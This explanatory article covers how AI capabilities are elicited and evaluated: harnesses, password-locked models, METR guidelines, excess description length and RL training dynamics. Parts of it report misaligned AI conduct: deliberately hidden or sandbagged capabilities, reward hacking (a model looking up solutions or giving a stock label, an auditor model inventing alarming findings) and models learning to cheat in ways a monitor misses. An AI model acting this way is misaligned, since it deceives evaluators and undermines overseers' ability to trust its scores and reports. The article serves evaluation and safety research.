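| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Going from low to maximum effort added 45 points with the standard harness but less than one point with the adapter. A plausible explanation is that, under the standard harness, the model spent much of its extra thinking redoing work from earlier turns. An evaluator who had tried only that harness would have concluded that the model needed maximum effort to do well, when it mostly needed to retain its earlier reasoning. The small differences in the adapter column may well be due to chance, because ARC Prize uses a single run for each score.

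More thinking can make a model perform worse. On the standard harness, low effort did much worse than no thinking, and METR describes agents that check every step so carefully that they run out of budget before finishing. More thinking can also reduce the total cost. Maximum effort was the cheapest setting with both harnesses, probably because a model that has figured out a game needs fewer moves.

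Repeated sampling, which pass@k measures, also leaves the model unchanged, but it needs a way to pick out the right answer. Suppose that each attempt is right with probability p, and that a checker accepts every right answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability f. If the evaluator keeps the first answer that the checker accepts, then

chance that an accepted answer is right = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

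If the model is right 20% of the time (p) and the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones (f), the chance that an accepted answer is right is 0.2 / 0.24, or 83%. If the model is right only 1% of the time, that chance falls to 0.01 / 0.0595, or 17%. More attempts make it more likely that the checker will accept an answer, but they don't make an accepted answer more likely to be right. Taking the most common answer removes the need for a checker, but it works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, and it doesn't work for essays.

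### Fine-tuning on demonstrations

Fine-tuning for elicitation requires examples of the task done well. Training on them adjusts the weights so that the model is more likely to produce similar work. This can remove refusals and bad habits even if nobody knows a prompt that would. The risk is that training teaches the model something new.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested the method in 2024 on their password-locked models. They first trained a fairly strong model to do a task well, then trained a copy to give those good answers only when given the password. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password. They used separate problems for locking the model, unlocking it and measuring the result.

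| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weak model it imitated | Demonstrations | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions | Nearly all |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | DeepSeek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions | Nearly all |
| Explaining errors in code | 3,726 | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Reference explanations | Well short of all |
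| Multiple-choice questions | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Correct answers | Nearly all |

Sometimes a single demonstration recovered most of the hidden performance, though the multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. The shortfall on explaining errors seems to come from the demonstrations rather than the lock. Demonstrations written by the strong model itself brought performance very close to the ceiling on every task. The reference explanations were good, but the locked model probably couldn't imitate them well.

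Poor demonstrations were a bigger problem. When the researchers used answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below its own hidden ability, and more demonstrations didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. If the new model was much better than the old one, those tests could have understated its abilities. Human demonstrations would have the same problem once a model can do a task better than the demonstrators.

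Training on demonstrations from one area of mathematics recovered performance in the others, and training on some locked capabilities often unlocked others behind different passwords. But training on tasks that were never locked worked poorly, so an evaluator can't count on general helpfulness training to bring out a specific hidden skill.

### Reinforcement learning against the grader

RL needs no demonstrations, only a grader that can tell good attempts from bad ones, so in principle it can find methods that no demonstrator would have thought of.

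Greenblatt and colleagues' simplest version was expert iteration. The locked model answered 640 problems without the password, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the 64 best answers. They repeated this process 50 times. They also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Both approaches could recover most of the hidden performance on writing code and explaining errors. They did worse on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at mathematics that there were few right answers to reinforce. RL recovered nothing from a model trained to produce random text when the password was missing.

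If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 640 attempts has a 47% chance of containing at least one success (1 − 0.999⁶⁴⁰). If it succeeds once in 100,000, the chance is 0.6%, and 50 such batches would probably contain none. Partial credit can help in such cases, though in these experiments it only sped up training somewhat. Training that added demonstrations of middling quality to RL often reached a high score in fewer steps than RL alone.

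Of these methods, RL also depends most on the grader. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to copy demonstrations however good the grader is, but RL reinforces anything that scores well, including reward hacking. A large gain after RL is therefore weak evidence of a latent skill until someone has read the answers.

### A harder lock: The Elicitation Game

These locks may have been easy to open, so Hofstätter and colleagues built tougher ones in 2025 using circuit-breaking. An ordinary lock trains only the model's answers, whereas circuit-breaking also trains its internal activity to be different when the password is missing. The researchers then compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which pushes the model's behaviour in a particular direction by changing values inside it as it runs.

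Hofstätter and colleagues tested models on multiple-choice questions relevant to weapons of mass destruction and on programming tasks. On the multiple-choice questions, prompting elicited the full capability of both the ordinary and the circuit-broken models. Worked examples and prefilling helped, especially together, but steering failed. On the programming tasks, only fine-tuning elicited the circuit-broken model's capability. Fine-tuning it only to stop refusing also worked, without any demonstrations of programming. The difference between the tasks makes sense, since a multiple-choice answer needs only one correct letter, while a program requires the model to perform well over many lines. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

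Both kinds of lock are still in use. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) looks for the parts of a model that hide a capability by comparing the locked model with a version that behaves more honestly. It produces the more honest version by prefilling, which recovers part of the capability. It does not use the password, because an evaluator who knew the password would not need elicitation.

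How much these experiments reveal about naturally latent capabilities is less clear. Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons for thinking that a natural capability could be harder to elicit:

- A password-locked model can follow a simple rule, which training may be able to switch off quickly. A natural capability may depend on the context in much more complicated ways.
- The locked models had learned to make a real, if poor, attempt at each task. This gave RL something to build on, and a model that never tries the right approach offers nothing to reinforce.
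- The researchers had trained the strong models specifically for the tasks, so the good answers may have been unusually close to the surface.

They also tested whether locks are easy to undo only because researchers add them at the end of training. They trained small transformers, with 18 million parameters, on a toy task of applying a series of functions to some numbers. Models that had the lock from the start needed 2 to 4 times as much data to unlock as models that received it later, but the amount was still small.

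An artificial elicitation gap can also be harder to close than a natural one. A lock is meant to suppress a capability, and circuit-breaking is meant to make the lock more resistant. Only a harness that discarded its reasoning was suppressing GPT-6.2 Astra's skill at games. Some natural gaps are probably much easier to close than an artificial one, and others much harder, so the recovery rates from these experiments shouldn't be read as a forecast for any particular model.

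### Tuning on one set of tasks and scoring on another

An evaluator who tries many methods and reports the best score will overestimate the model, even if they are honest. Suppose a model would solve half of all possible tasks with any of 20 prompts. On a test of 100 tasks, each prompt's score has a standard error of 5 points. If the 20 scores vary independently, the best will be about 1.9 standard errors above the average, at around 59%. The apparent 9-point gain from elicitation would vanish on new tasks. In practice, the prompts are tested on the same tasks, so their scores are correlated and the overestimate is usually smaller.

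A harness can overfit much more badly, because people can write their own solutions into it. The technology news site The Decoder reported that, in tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted harness scored 97.1% on one ARC-AGI-3 environment and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness had supplied the strategy for the first game. OpenAI's two settings are less prone to this problem, because they are general features and ARC Prize measured their effect on unpublished games.

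Under METR's guidelines, evaluators improve the prompt, the harness and the fine-tuning on a development set, then run the result on a separate test set. They sort the failures they see into three types. Spurious failures, such as refusals, software bugs or an agent waiting for permission it will never get, have an easy fix that works nearly everywhere. Real failures, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others.

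Evaluators work on the development set until they have eliminated the spurious failures and dealt with all the other major types of failure, or with the top five if new types keep appearing. On the test set, they may still fix a spurious failure and rerun the task, or even count it as a success, but they must leave real failures as they are. They can patch tradeoff failures on both sets, or fix them on the development set and accept any that remain on the test set.

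METR allows repairs at test time to estimate what a more determined team could achieve without doing all of that team's work. The method's weak point is sorting real failures from spurious ones that could be fixed. METR lists difficulty compressing what an agent has learned on a long task into the space available as a real failure, but a similar problem held back OpenAI's models on ARC-AGI-3, and changing two settings fixed much of it. METR acknowledges that its method will underestimate what a model can do if evaluators mistake fixable failures for real ones, and overestimate it if they are too quick to call failures spurious.

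Under the guidelines, a third party can read the test transcripts and check whether the evaluators classified each remaining failure correctly. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests overfitting. A drop in the total score after evaluators rerun "spurious" failures is evidence of gaming, since fixing bugs should not make a model worse. METR also suggests running the whole procedure on a password-locked model to see whether the procedure recovers the full score. When METR published the guidelines in 2024, it described them as reasoned guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

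### When a failed attempt shows that a capability is absent

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often want to conclude that a model can't do something because they couldn't get it to do it. Failed attempts alone support only a narrower claim. If a model fails all of n independent attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 3/n. After 300 failures, the success rate could still be about 1%, and a user who made 1,000 attempts at that rate would almost certainly succeed at least once. The limit also applies only to the method and the kinds of task that the evaluator tried.

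Evaluators have to specify what they want to rule out. One possibility is that someone will bring out the capability by prompting or modifying the model. In that case the evaluators stand in for the attackers, and it matters whether they have more skill, time and money than the attackers do. A hundred full-time contractors probably outmatch a lone terrorist, but they don't outmatch everyone who will ever work on AI, and methods improve after the test. A developer that keeps the weights secure can repeat the test as new methods appear and withdraw the model if the results change, but it can't withdraw weights that are already public.

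The other possibility is that something in ordinary use will bring out a capability that the test did not. Evaluators could test a version of the model trained to comply with every request. This works if they can list the reasons the model might do badly and if the training removes those reasons. The training probably removes a general reluctance to do harm, because that reluctance would show up often during training. It may not remove a habit of imitating people, which could hold the model back on tasks that people do badly.

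Fine-tuning the model on the task itself allows a stronger argument, with three assumptions:

1. If the model does worse than it could on the test tasks, it also does so on the training tasks.
2. Training penalises this underperformance.
3. Training removes the underperformance that it penalises.

If all three hold, a low score after training is good evidence that the capability is absent. Each can fail, though.

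The training tasks may not include any on which the model underperforms. Suppose evaluators write ten dangerous tasks and randomly assign five to training and five to testing. If the model underperforms on only one task, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test set and the model is never trained on it. A larger sample would help, but dangerous tasks are expensive to write. Evaluators may also deliberately make the two sets different to avoid teaching the skill they are testing for. A high score is then stronger evidence of a latent capability, but a low score is weaker evidence that the capability is absent.

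The training signal may not penalise underperformance either. Training on demonstrations doesn't reward a model for doing better than the demonstrator, and a grader that can't tell a good attempt from an excellent one won't reward the model for the excellent one. This can matter even if the model is better than people at only some things. AI agents on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did. An agent that learned to work like a person might do worse than it would have done working in its own way.

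Finally, training can fail to remove a problem even when it penalises it. There may be too few demonstrations, or RL may never produce a successful attempt to reinforce. If the model underperforms only rarely, fixing this barely changes the average performance that training optimises. This kind of training may also be unable to target some abilities, such as learning over a month of work, even though a model might acquire them by generalising from shorter tasks. These failures would be harder to rule out if a model were underperforming deliberately.

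Researchers can test the last two assumptions with locked models, because they know the hidden ability is there and can see whether a given method recovers it. A method that works on many kinds of lock is more likely to work on natural cases. But researchers can only hide an ability they have already brought out, so these experiments can't cover abilities that nobody has found yet.

METR asks its evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. This is not proof, since one of a hundred untried ideas might still do so. METR suggests checking the declaration afterwards by having another team try to beat the result.

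## Telling an elicited capability from a newly taught one

Suppose two models each score 20% on a set of chemistry problems, and fine-tuning on the same examples raises both to 80%. The first model may have already known the chemistry but misunderstood the task, while the second learned the chemistry from the examples. The scores alone can't distinguish these cases. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) argues that loss curves and the number of examples a model needs can't distinguish them either. Researchers know the answer in advance only in artificial cases, such as the password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues.

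The distinction between eliciting a skill and teaching it matters most for dangerous skills. Someone with little money may be able to elicit a latent skill with a few examples, but to teach a skill the model lacks, they have to supply the missing information, which costs more and is easier to predict. The distinction also matters to a developer who wants a useful skill, because a latent one may need only a small training set.

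### Training very few parameters

One approach is to restrict how much training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* compares training only a few randomly chosen parameters with full fine-tuning, which adjusts them all. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The pattern held across task formats, subject areas and model families, including reasoning models.

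A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, fits the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered. If P is the number of parameters, a curve of this kind can take the form

fraction recovered = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(log₁₀ P − b)))

where b sets the halfway point and a sets the steepness. To take round numbers for illustration, a curve that passes through 50% at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000 has b = 2 and a ≈ 1.47. It gives 19% at 10 parameters and 81% at 1,000. A few numbers can apparently direct a model to knowledge that they are far too small to contain.

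In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 mathematical word problems. Its accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with only 13 trained parameters. Those parameters take up 26 bytes, about as much as the text "solve each problem in steps". Fixed random matrices, which contain no information about mathematics, spread the 13 numbers across the model's weights. Twenty-six bytes seems too little to teach a model to solve word problems.

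The size of the gain depends on the baseline, though. A second comparison takes its baseline from another team's evaluation, in which the same untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K. Against that baseline, training 13 parameters adds less than 4 points. The other 12 points may come from a difference in prompts or scoring. The harder tests are better evidence. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the model scored 40.3% untrained, 50.1% with 13 trained parameters, 53.2% with 196 and 55.2% with all 7.6 billion. Training 13 parameters produced about two thirds of the gain from full training.

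Fine-tuning on worked solutions did much worse at this size, reaching only 83% on GSM8K with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues estimate that it needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL. They hypothesize that worked solutions contain a lot of irrelevant detail, such as their wording, which the model has to store along with the useful part. The pass-or-fail mark used in RL carries at most one bit of information, but that information is relevant to the task.

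If updating very few parameters is enough to produce a capability, the capability was almost certainly latent. A capability that appears only after a large update may have been missing, but it may also have been latent, because the training method could have changed more parameters than necessary.

### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues measure how much information a model absorbs rather than how many parameters change. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), starts from the model's loss on an example, which is −log₂ of the probability the model assigned to the right answer. A probability of 25% means a loss of 2 bits, and 50% means 1 bit.

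The formula comes from a thought experiment. Alice has a set of questions with answers, and Bob has only the questions. They start with identical copies of a model and agree on how to train it. Alice sends Bob the first answer in a code based on the model's predictions, so less likely answers take more bits. Both train their copies on that example before she sends the next answer. At the end Bob has the same trained model as Alice, and the number of bits she sent is the sum of the losses.

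Some of those bits went on details that even the trained model can't predict. The final loss on held-out examples shows how many such bits remain per example, so for n training examples

EDL = Σ (loss on each example before training on it) − n × (final test loss)

If the losses on four examples are 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5 bits and the final test loss is 0.4, then

EDL = 4.0 − 4 × 0.4 = 2.4 bits

The first example accounts for 1.6 of these bits. Suppose a second model also starts at a loss of 2.0 and ends at 0.4, but its loss falls in a straight line over 1,000 examples. Its loss averages 0.8 bits above the final value, so its EDL is about 800 bits. The two models have the same losses before and after training, but the second absorbed over 300 times as much information.

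EDL should be zero when there is nothing to learn. Suppose that someone assigns random answers to 100 four-option questions. Each answer takes 2 bits to encode, so all 100 take 200 bits. The model can memorise them if it trains on them repeatedly, but the answer to each new question will still take 2 bits, so the EDL is 200 − 100 × 2 = 0. If memorising makes the model confidently wrong on new questions, the EDL is negative.

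Learning a format is harder to separate out. If every answer in the training data begins "The answer is", a model that can already solve the problems will have a high loss on the first few examples because it words its answers differently. Its EDL will rise quickly without any gain in problem-solving. If the model can't solve the problems either, its EDL per example may fall as it learns the wording and then rise as it starts to learn the skill. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

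They also expect the curves to have different shapes for another reason. When a skill is latent, the first examples mostly show the model which of its abilities to use. "4", "2 × 2" and "a simple addition problem" all reasonably answer "What is 2 + 2?", and one example may be enough to show which is wanted. A missing skill may have many parts. If a task requires 50 separate facts and each example shows one at random, it takes about 225 examples on average to see them all. Until then the model keeps failing on the facts it hasn't seen, and extra examples can become more useful as the model gets closer to having seen every fact.

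### Evidence that the two cases differ

Experiments support this prediction. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits from a single example can unlock a large fraction of a model's maximum performance when the capability is latent, while teaching a model to a comparable level takes orders of magnitude more information. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and following instructions. Donoway and colleagues also summarise companion experiments on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. As the dataset grew, EDL per token fell steadily when training elicited a latent capability, but rose at first when training taught a new one. When the researchers shuffled the labels, EDL dropped to nearly zero, as expected.

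In the most convincing experiment, researchers first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with the usual symbol, and then fine-tuned it on a related target task. This fine-tuning looked like elicitation, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The target task was the same with or without the earlier training, so that training must have caused the change.

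The distinction is also useful to developers who fine-tune with adapters, small sets of extra parameters trained while the original weights stay fixed. An adapter falls behind full fine-tuning once it has to absorb too many bits per parameter. The limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter in elicitation and more than 1 in teaching. No theory yet explains these values.

EDL has to be interpreted alongside the improvement in performance, because a model that failed to learn a missing skill would also have a low EDL. EDL also depends on the training procedure, so changing the learning rate can change it even for the same model and data. The current theory covers only supervised fine-tuning, which leaves out the training method that people argue about most.

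### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Developers train many reasoning models with RL on problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers disagree about whether this training only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do or can also produce new abilities. Much of the evidence comes from comparing pass@k before and after training.

Running exactly k attempts and checking for at least one success gives a noisy estimate, so researchers run a larger number, n, and count the c successes. Then

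pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. If 2 of 100 attempts succeed, pass@10 is 1 − (90 × 89)/(100 × 99), or 19%. For the same model, pass@1 is 2% and pass@50 is 75%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual problems. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and usually overtook them. The table shows one of the paper's training runs, in which Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 2,000 competition-style mathematics problems. The test set had 821 others.

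| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the test problems, RL training nearly tripled the model's success rate on single attempts, but the share of problems it could solve in 256 attempts fell by 5 percentage points. Of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 competition, the base model solved 23 at least once and the RL-trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the RL-trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

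Distillation, a different kind of training, did raise the whole curve. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and the distilled model beat its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. So pass@k can detect new abilities, at least when they come from a stronger teacher model.

A mathematics problem can also count as solved because of a lucky guess, and the risk grows with k. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems and found at least one valid derivation for most of them. Validity is difficult to judge, however, and one of the two base-model solutions they print as correct gets the right answer, 73, after two arithmetic errors of 100 that cancel out. Programming results showed the same trend, and lucky guesses are less of a concern there because it is nearly impossible to guess a program that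 passes all its tests.

### Small datasets and random rewards

In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on just 1,000 questions with written reasoning, and it beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. This also seems to support the view that post-training mostly elicits existing abilities, because 1,000 examples is tiny compared with a pretraining dataset. But the reasoning was long and came from a stronger model, so this was distillation, which Yue and colleagues found could add abilities. The number of examples doesn't show how much information the model took from them.

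*Spurious Rewards*, by Shao, Li and colleagues, is stronger evidence. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, given regardless of whether its answers were right. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the training must have brought out something the model already did, such as working through problems in code. The same rewards produced little improvement in Llama and OLMo models. Morris and colleagues also found Qwen easier to improve than Llama with very small updates, and they suggest that its pretraining data may have contained similar problems. Results from Qwen are therefore weak evidence of what RL does in general.

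### The case for new abilities

Liu and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from ProRL (2025), a much longer RL run. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), they argue that prolonged training can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model fails on even after extensive sampling.

Average pass@256 could also fall even as a model gains new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the fall to too much practice on problems the model can already solve, which makes its attempts more alike. The researchers found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times in a row became solvable during RL. Some of this would be luck, since a model that succeeds once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and then a 40% chance of at least one success in the next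 256. The result of a second experiment is harder to attribute to luck. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all 8 attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks they used.

The best evidence on when this happens comes from models whose entire training history is known. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. They then used RL to train the models on problems of various lengths and measured pass@128, counting an attempt as correct only if every step was right, which rules out most lucky guesses.

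On problems of 2 to 10 operations, RL improved pass@1 but never pass@128, which matches Yue and colleagues' result. On longer problems, the outcome depended on the training data. RL on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, both on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard did not reliably raise it.

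The models also needed some exposure to a problem's setting during pretraining. The researchers wrote the same arithmetic as stories in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. If a setting made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to transfer the skill to it. When it made up 1%, even with only the simplest problems, RL transferred the skill to problems in that setting with as many as 20 operations.

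Zhang and colleagues think this reconciles the two sides. Standard mathematics and programming tests cover material that is common in pretraining data, so RL has little left to add. Studies that found new abilities mostly used unfamiliar tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested models with 100 million parameters on artificial problems, so the 1% figure probably won't carry over to a large model. But their explanation also fits the later evidence, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, an August 2026 review, likewise attributes many of the conflicting findings to how well the base model already suits the task.

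Theory supports the same conclusion, because RL needs some successful attempts to reinforce. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that the usual methods can make no progress without them. A language model normally gives every possible text some tiny probability, so in practice progress depends on whether a success turns up in the number of attempts the developer can run. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that something else, such as a sequence of easier problems, first has to bring the hardest problems within reach.

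### A difference of kind or of degree

A model can be able to do every step of a problem and still almost never solve the whole problem. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model solves the problem about once in 4.5 million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If RL raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model succeeds 21% of the time. Judged by pass@256, the model would appear to have gained a new ability, although training only made it more reliable at steps it could already do. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL works roughly this way and counts the result as a new capability. Someone who looked only at the individual steps could just as reasonably call it elicitation.

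The success rate can also be expressed in bits. Picking out one success among N attempts takes log₂ N bits, so a model that succeeds once in 50 attempts is about 6 bits short of a reliable answer. A model that succeeds once in 1,024 is 10 bits short, and on the 30-step problem the gap is 22 bits. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even choosing words at random would eventually produce a correct solution, given an astronomically large number of attempts. This scale has no natural point where a capability stops being latent, so a cutoff of 256 attempts or 100 parameters is a choice about how much effort counts as "little added information".

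The best argument that elicitation and teaching differ in kind is that their EDL curves have different shapes, one falling from the start and the other rising first. But those shapes come from fairly clean examples, and many real tasks probably involve both. The Alignment Forum post *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* describes a case where the balance seems to shift with the amount of data. With about 2,000 examples, fine-tuning models on their own answers recovered 91% to 99% of the gain from correct answers. Nearly all of that gain must have been latent, since nobody gave the models the correct answers. With about 30,000 examples this no longer held, because correct answers kept improving the models more than their own answers did. The extra gain may come from teaching, or from latent ability that the simpler method couldn't reach.

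For most purposes, it is more useful to ask what resources it would take to get the capability, and who has them, than whether it was elicited or taught. The resources needed depend on how hard the right update is to find as well as how much information it contains. Morris and colleagues' 13 parameters fit in 26 bytes, but one training run took about 90,000 graded attempts and needed problems with known answers. Once someone has done that work, anyone with a copy of the model's weights and the fixed matrices can reuse the 26 bytes with almost no effort.

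## How an evaluation becomes training

Morris and colleagues' 90,000 graded attempts were at problems from GSM8K, which other researchers use as a benchmark. The same problems can be used for evaluation and RL because both need a task, an environment and a grader. An evaluator only records the scores, while a developer doing RL uses them to change the model's weights, then has it try again. Brendan Foody, chief executive of Mercor, which sells tasks and environments to AI developers, says in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* that the same rubric or unit tests can serve either purpose.

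Barber and Denain's article for Epoch AI gives the example of a simulated Bloomberg terminal, the system that many financial analysts use to look up data. A task might ask for the five-year growth rates of a list of companies, and the grader checks the figures. A simulated spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks. Coding environments more often have one task each, because it is fairly cheap to restore a project's files to their state before a bug fix.

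### One training step

Take the interpretability task from earlier, in which an agent has to explain the two parts of a small circuit, and count an attempt as a success only if it gets full marks on the rubric. In GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, one training step works like this:

1. The model attempts the task several times, say 8. The attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
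2. The grader gives each attempt a reward, here 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
3. The training program compares each reward with the rest of the group.
4. It adjusts the weights to make the text and actions in the better attempts more likely, and those in the worse attempts less likely.

The comparison in step 3 uses a group-relative score:

relative score = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

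If 2 of the 8 attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success gets 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. If all 8 attempts succeed or all 8 fail, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the task in that step.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. A single success among 64 attempts gets +7.9, while each success in a group where half the attempts succeed gets only +1. This helps if the rare success is a real discovery, but a rare grading mistake can also have a large effect.

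The score applies to the whole attempt. If an agent runs five pointless experiments before the useful one and succeeds, training makes all six more likely. The pointless ones should also appear in failed attempts, so their effects partly cancel over many training steps.

Partial marks can provide a signal even when no attempt is fully right. Suppose eight attempts get 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 marks out of 8. The two best get +1.41, the two worst get −1.41 and the rest get 0. But the best attempts earned only half the marks, so the signal helps only if whatever earns partial marks is a step towards a full solution.

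### Which tasks a model can learn from

The model learns from a group of attempts at a task only if the group contains both successes and failures. If the n attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate | Chance of a mixed group, 8 attempts | Chance of a mixed group, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 6% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% |
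| 30% | 94% | nearly 100% |
| 70% | 94% | nearly 100% |
| 98% | 15% | 73% |

These figures fit industry rules of thumb. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% success rate, the chance of at least one success is 73% in 64 attempts and 92% in 128. Foody looks for tasks that the model fails on a single attempt but solves once or twice in 16.

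One interviewee suggested that a developer might also discard a task when it becomes too easy, once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Such a task would still produce groups of attempts with both successes and failures, so the developer would presumably discard it because the same computation improves the model more on harder tasks.

A task with no successes could be impossible. One founder of a company that builds training environments would accept such a task only if a second person had solved it without seeing the answer. Benchmarks need the same check. Another interviewee suggested mixing tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because training on the easier ones can help a model solve the hardest.

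Reinforcement learning (RL) needs some successful attempts to learn from, so it favours skills the model already shows occasionally. This is one reason researchers disagree about whether RL adds new abilities.

### How training magnifies grader errors

Suppose 2% of a model's attempts succeed, and the grader passes all of those but also 3% of the failures. Out of 10,000 attempts, the grader passes 200 successes and 294 of the 9,800 failures, so about 60% of the rewarded attempts are failures. As with repeated sampling, a grader that works well on easy tasks may be much too lax for hard ones.

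In an evaluation, this grader would report a score of about 5% instead of 2%. Its effect on training depends on which failures it passes. If it passes failures at random, a failed attempt earns an average reward of 0.03 and a real solution earns 1, so training still favours real solutions in the long run. But if it always passes one particular trick, that trick earns as much as a real solution. If training then made both more common at the same rate, the model would end up passing almost every time, using the trick about three times for every two real solutions. A trick that is easier than solving the task would probably spread faster than real solutions.

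Reward hacking means getting a high score from the grader without doing the intended task. For example, if a developer used only AgenticInterpBench's label marks as a reward, a model could learn to answer "mapper", a very common label, every time. In coding tasks, models have looked up the solution or read later versions of the project, which contain the fix.

Graders that use judgement are harder to protect. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to question other AI models and uncover unwanted behaviour. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, then for identifying a behaviour they had planted in the other model's instructions. Both rewards failed because the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established.

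Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better. Rosu and Wang also had to include models with nothing planted in them, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. With half the training devoted to avoiding false alarms, Haiku scored 72.7 for audit quality, ahead of the larger Claude Opus 4.6 at 68.0. The training tasks could teach a useful skill, but only after two failed attempts at designing the reward.

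Developers can also use a second program to monitor attempts for cheating and penalise what it catches, but the model may then learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative called GRAFT. When the monitor detects a hack, the resulting update changes only a separate set of parameters, which the researchers delete after training. This could prevent even hacks that the monitor had missed, and the models still learned the intended task. So far the researchers have tested GRAFT only on small models with simple monitors.

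### The market for tasks and environments

Around the start of 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at companies that build RL environments and at both leading and newer AI developers. Customers used the environment companies' products mainly for RL. An employee of one startup estimated that requests for RL outnumbered requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to 1.

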